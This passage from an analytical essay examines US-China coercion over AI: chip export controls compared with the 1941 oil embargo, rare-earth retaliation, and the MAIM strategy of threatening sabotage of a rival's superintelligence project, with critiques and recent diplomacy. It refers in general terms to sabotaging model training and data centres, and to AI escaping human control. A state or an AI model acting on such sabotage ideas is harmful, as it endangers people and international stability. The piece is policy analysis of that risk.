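Chip exports can also serve deterrence. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers whether the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking tools to keep China reliant on imported chips, which would give it more to lose in a confrontation. This works only while the exports continue, because a cut-off can no longer be threatened once it has been imposed. Roosevelt could likewise threaten Japan with an oil embargo before July 1941, but afterwards he could only offer to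 lift it.

### China's rare-earth controls

In September 2025 the United States introduced its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. China responded in October with a much larger measure. It dramatically widened the export controls it had imposed in April on certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronics, and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year and Washington suspended the affiliates rule. Both governments have since extended their suspensions to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026)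 reports the American extension.

This looks like successful compellence. China threatened a damaging loss of supplies, and the United States withdrew a rule that was already in force. But the bargain also covered tariffs and other issues, so it is hard to say how much the rare earths threat contributed to the result. Each government could tell its public that the other had backed down. The concessions are also easy to reverse, so either side can restart the pressure if the other breaks the truce.

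George would probably have called China's move defensive, a type B demand in his scheme, if it aimed to undo the affiliates rule, which Washington had only just introduced. An American official could reply that China had already restricted rare earths in April, and that the October controls went far beyond what was needed to reverse one rule. If Beijing had used the controls to regain access to the chips it lost in 2022, George might have called that blackmail. As Levy argued about George's definition in general, the answer depends on which action one treats as the first encroachment. Here the affiliates rule seems the most natural starting point, since China got it suspended but did not get the chip controls lifted.

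China's success also had limits. Washington introduced the remote-access rule while the truce was still in force. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

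Five days later Beijing extended a separate suspension of mineral controls until January 27 rather than escalate, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). It may have wanted to protect negotiations over a lasting trade deal. Still, it had reason to doubt that an American concession on one restriction would prevent another.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

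Several writers have compared the chip controls with the oil embargo. The investor Ray Dalio warned that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). A column in the Washington Examiner, *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, made the same comparison but described the controls as necessary. ChinaTalk's interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, covers parallels including a rival's drive for self-reliance, bureaucratic fights over export controls and poor intelligence about the other side.

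However, a navy burns its oil and eventually stops without more. A lab that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has, although it will fall behind competitors that keep buying. China therefore faces no deadline to either fight or submit. It would also gain less from conquest. Japan could hope to seize oilfields and pump from them, but a captured chip factory would still need machines, materials and expertise from several other countries.

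American pressure on China has also been more gradual, tightening unevenly over four years, whereas Japan lost nearly all its American trade at once. China can retaliate economically in a way that Japan could not, as the rare-earth dispute showed. And a war between two nuclear powers would be far more dangerous for both than the war Japan's leaders chose in 1941.

The most important difference is that Washington has made no demand of China comparable to the one Japan understood and found intolerable. Beijing can therefore endure the controls, work around them and bargain over other things without openly defying an ultimatum. If the United States cut off the remaining chip supplies and offered to restore them only if China halted frontier AI development, China would have a stated way to end the pressure, but it would also face the kind of demand that George and Simons thought had driven Japan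 to war.

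## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Instead of withholding chips, a government could threaten to damage its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a strategy on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to answer any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

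The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Other governments would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, using methods that range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation.

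The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the mechanism is different. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the sabotage comes before the project succeeds. They still call it deterrence, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt the project.

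In Schelling's terms, an act of sabotage is forcible action, while the threat of sabotage is coercion by denial. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, found a weakness in such threats. If the threatened harm is the loss of the programme, a government that gives up the programme loses about as much as one that defies the threat and is sabotaged, so a government that sees some chance of escaping sabotage may as well defy the threat.

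The threat is even weaker against a project already under way. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a government and costs 30, and successful sabotage would leave the government with nothing. Before starting, the government will hold back if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above 70 per cent. Once it has spent 20 of the 30, it risks only another 10 by continuing, so the chance must exceed 90 per cent before stopping makes sense. The damage that stopping would do to the government's reputation is a separate difficulty.

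Sabotage may delay an AI project without destroying it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers could usually restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and that attacks on computing hardware would probably miss much of it. A delay is a small penalty when success could bring world dominance. MIRI concludes that the coercer would probably have to threaten things other than the AI project, which makes war more likely.

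Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and threats tied to the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. If it continued anyway, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but those next steps sound much like the wider threats that worry MIRI.

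### A demand to halt, worked through

A threat to sabotage an intelligence recursion that nobody has begun is deterrence, but the time for purely deterrent threats may be short. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A government would need compellence to stop work already under way. For example, it might threaten sabotage unless its rival stops all training runs above a stated amount of computation by March 1 and lets inspectors into its large data centres.

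If the target carries on as before, the coercer must attack on March 1 or let the deadline pass. Kennedy escaped a similar position with the blockade, but it is hard to think of an equivalent here, because a training run takes place inside the target's territory and doesn't have to cross any barrier the coercer could set up.

The coercer could instead begin with mild sabotage and increase it, as in George's gradual turning of the screw. MIRI reports that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. There have been few such exercises, and their results depend on the players' assumptions, but they suggest that a government can get used to sabotage, much as it can to sanctions.

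Covert sabotage raises another problem for compellence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can deter whatever its source. That is plausible for deterrence, but a target told to stop a project has to know whose demand it must meet to end the attacks, and it may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary technical failure. The coercer would have to claim responsibility, at least in private, and so give up much of the advantage of acting covertly.

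The demand's numerical limit on computation does not fully answer Schelling's question of "how much", because the coercer cares about capability. A lab could split one large run into several smaller ones, or keep improving models it had already trained, which MIRI says can add considerably to what they can do. Better methods would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, after two years a lab could stay within the limit and still train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. The coercer would have to keep lowering the limit, and the target would see this as the series of new demands it feared.

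Inspection is meant to establish whether the target has complied, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs inspection to know when its threat should apply, but can get inspection only through a successful threat. The objection is less serious if the demand is for inspection itself, because anyone can see whether inspectors have been let in by the deadline. It is less certain what inspectors could establish once inside. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on verifying where chips are and on AI-assisted inspection of data centres, but *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees about ten months later, said that the world still lacked the tools to slow frontier development deliberately. Inspection would also show a hostile government where the target's most valuable equipment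 is.

After a halt, the target would still have its chips, staff and partly trained models, so it could resume much faster than the Soviets could have returned missiles to Cuba. Under MAIM, exposed data centres would serve as hostages in Schelling's sense, which helps explain why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But a target that agreed to leave them exposed would need to be very confident that the coercer would not attack anyway.

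The coercer would find it hard to convince its rival that it would not sabotage the halted projects or use the pause to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" about the peaceful use of superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could write a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments into the rules its AI systems follow, but doubts that it would accept such a constraint. The coercer could give the most convincing assurance by halting its own work under the same inspection, which would turn its demand into an offer of a mutual halt backed by a threat.

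### How much time a halt buys

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks.

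The estimate that a six-week halt would gain only three days is for one company whose competitors kept training, so it can't be applied to a halt across a whole country. It suggests that a demand aimed at a single well-known lab would achieve very little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would mean slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

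The effect of a halt also depends on which country stops. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. If only China stopped, the most dangerous systems would probably still arrive at about the same time, and China would be further behind when they did. That might satisfy a government worried mainly about a rival's power, but one worried about losing control of AI would need the leading country to stop as well.

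### Self-defence or encroachment

The demand to stop training looks like George's type A if the rival's project counts as an encroachment. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

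Calling these threats coercive does not settle much, because every deterrent threat is coercive. The disagreement is over how building superintelligence affects other states. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building it as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as governments understand the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, a government that attacked a commercial data centre in peacetime would find it hard to persuade others that it was defending itself. Levy's objection that the two parties will disagree about who is defending applies especially strongly here, since each could say that it was only trying not to fall behind.

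Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strongest against a state that is close to superintelligence and well ahead of everyone else. It does little to justify a leading state's demand that a rival stop trying to catch up. If the United States ordered China to stop while American labs continued, the demand would help create the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and George would have had good reason to call it blackmail. A demand that applied to both countries would be much easier to defend.

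### Observation, thresholds and premises

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough to know when to act. He points out that the things easiest to watch, such as chips and data centres, are imperfect guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built at comparatively low cost, partly through better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts, and it takes place in many labs at once. Spying might make matters worse, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up.

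Governments that can see little of a rival's AI work could overestimate or underestimate its progress. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss an important new design. If both sides know how little they can see, each may be tempted to strike first for fear that the other is about to.

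Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Agreed inspections and regular talks would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine. Still, officials who have publicly promised to sabotage a certain kind of project will find it harder to wait when they receive an ambiguous report.

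MIRI's main objection is that autonomous AI research is a very late place to draw the line. Labs will approach it gradually as AI systems take over more of the work, so a government could advance in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. Capabilities are also hard to predict, even for developers. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily.

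Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics of MAIM's red lines that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. A small act of sabotage could also show that a line had been crossed.

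Ambiguity suits deterrence better than compellence. A state that only has to hold back can stay well clear of an uncertain line, but a state told to stop needs to know what will end the pressure. Drawing the line earlier in AI development, as MIRI suggests, would make it clearer. But the chip factories and large data centres it would cover already exist, so much of the deterrent threat would become a compellent one.

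Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premises. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the country threatening sabotage, and he estimates the probability of three things:

| Premise | Probability, given those above it |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American development by at least six months | about 60% |
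| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. Delaney gives arguments on both sides of each premise. China's nuclear weapons might protect it even from a superintelligent opponent, for example, although a small lead in automated research could quickly grow into a large one. China might hesitate to attack for fear of retaliation, but it could start with minor sabotage and see how the United States reacted. American leaders might refuse to look weak, but they could say they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns. The last argument resembles Schelling's point that a target gives in more easily if it can deny giving in.

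The 25 per cent total rests on one researcher's judgements and is sensitive to them. If each of the three steps were 80 per cent likely, the total would be 51 per cent. More importantly, the steps describe compellence, since China attacks and the United States then stops. Delaney notes separately that an American government that expected this might decide not to race in the first place. That would be deterrence, which the 25 per cent does not clearly include.

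### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, suggests that the two governments formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. He combines these commitments with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which prevented open war between the Cold War powers because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being able to gain by doing so.

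Mazarr admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His proposal also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side absolute superiority. If it does, governments have little reason to risk a war over any particular advance. But *Pacing the Frontier* sees "a real risk" that development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change his conclusion.

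Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could survive the transition however it unfolded. They say explicitly that the strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. Neither RAND proposal would make a rival halt, and better-protected data centres would make a later threat of sabotage less credible. A government has to decide whether it mainly wants to stop the rival or to be safe if the rival succeeds.

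### Official positions and talks

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes. The paper recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Such an exercise could expose many of the problems with the March 1 demand before anyone made it.

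Press accounts of an online event where Stokes spoke put more emphasis on military strikes against Chinese data centres, as an extreme measure officials should prepare for. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), attributes the suggestion to the report itself, but none of the nine recommendations in the report's summary calls for strikes. One calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI.

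The United States and China have begun to open those channels. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government appears to have publicly demanded that the other halt frontier AI development or threatened to sabotage it.

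An incident channel would be useful if a training run failed and one side suspected the other of sabotage. The talks could also produce the kind of inducements George thought a coercer should offer. But permission to buy more of Nvidia's H200 chips may be worth little, since Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry. Better chips would be worth more, but they would help the labs that Washington wanted to stop. The tariff cuts under discussion cover only some $30 billion of imports on each side.

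Limits on American AI would address China's fears more directly. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also restrain its own in return for an American slowdown. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
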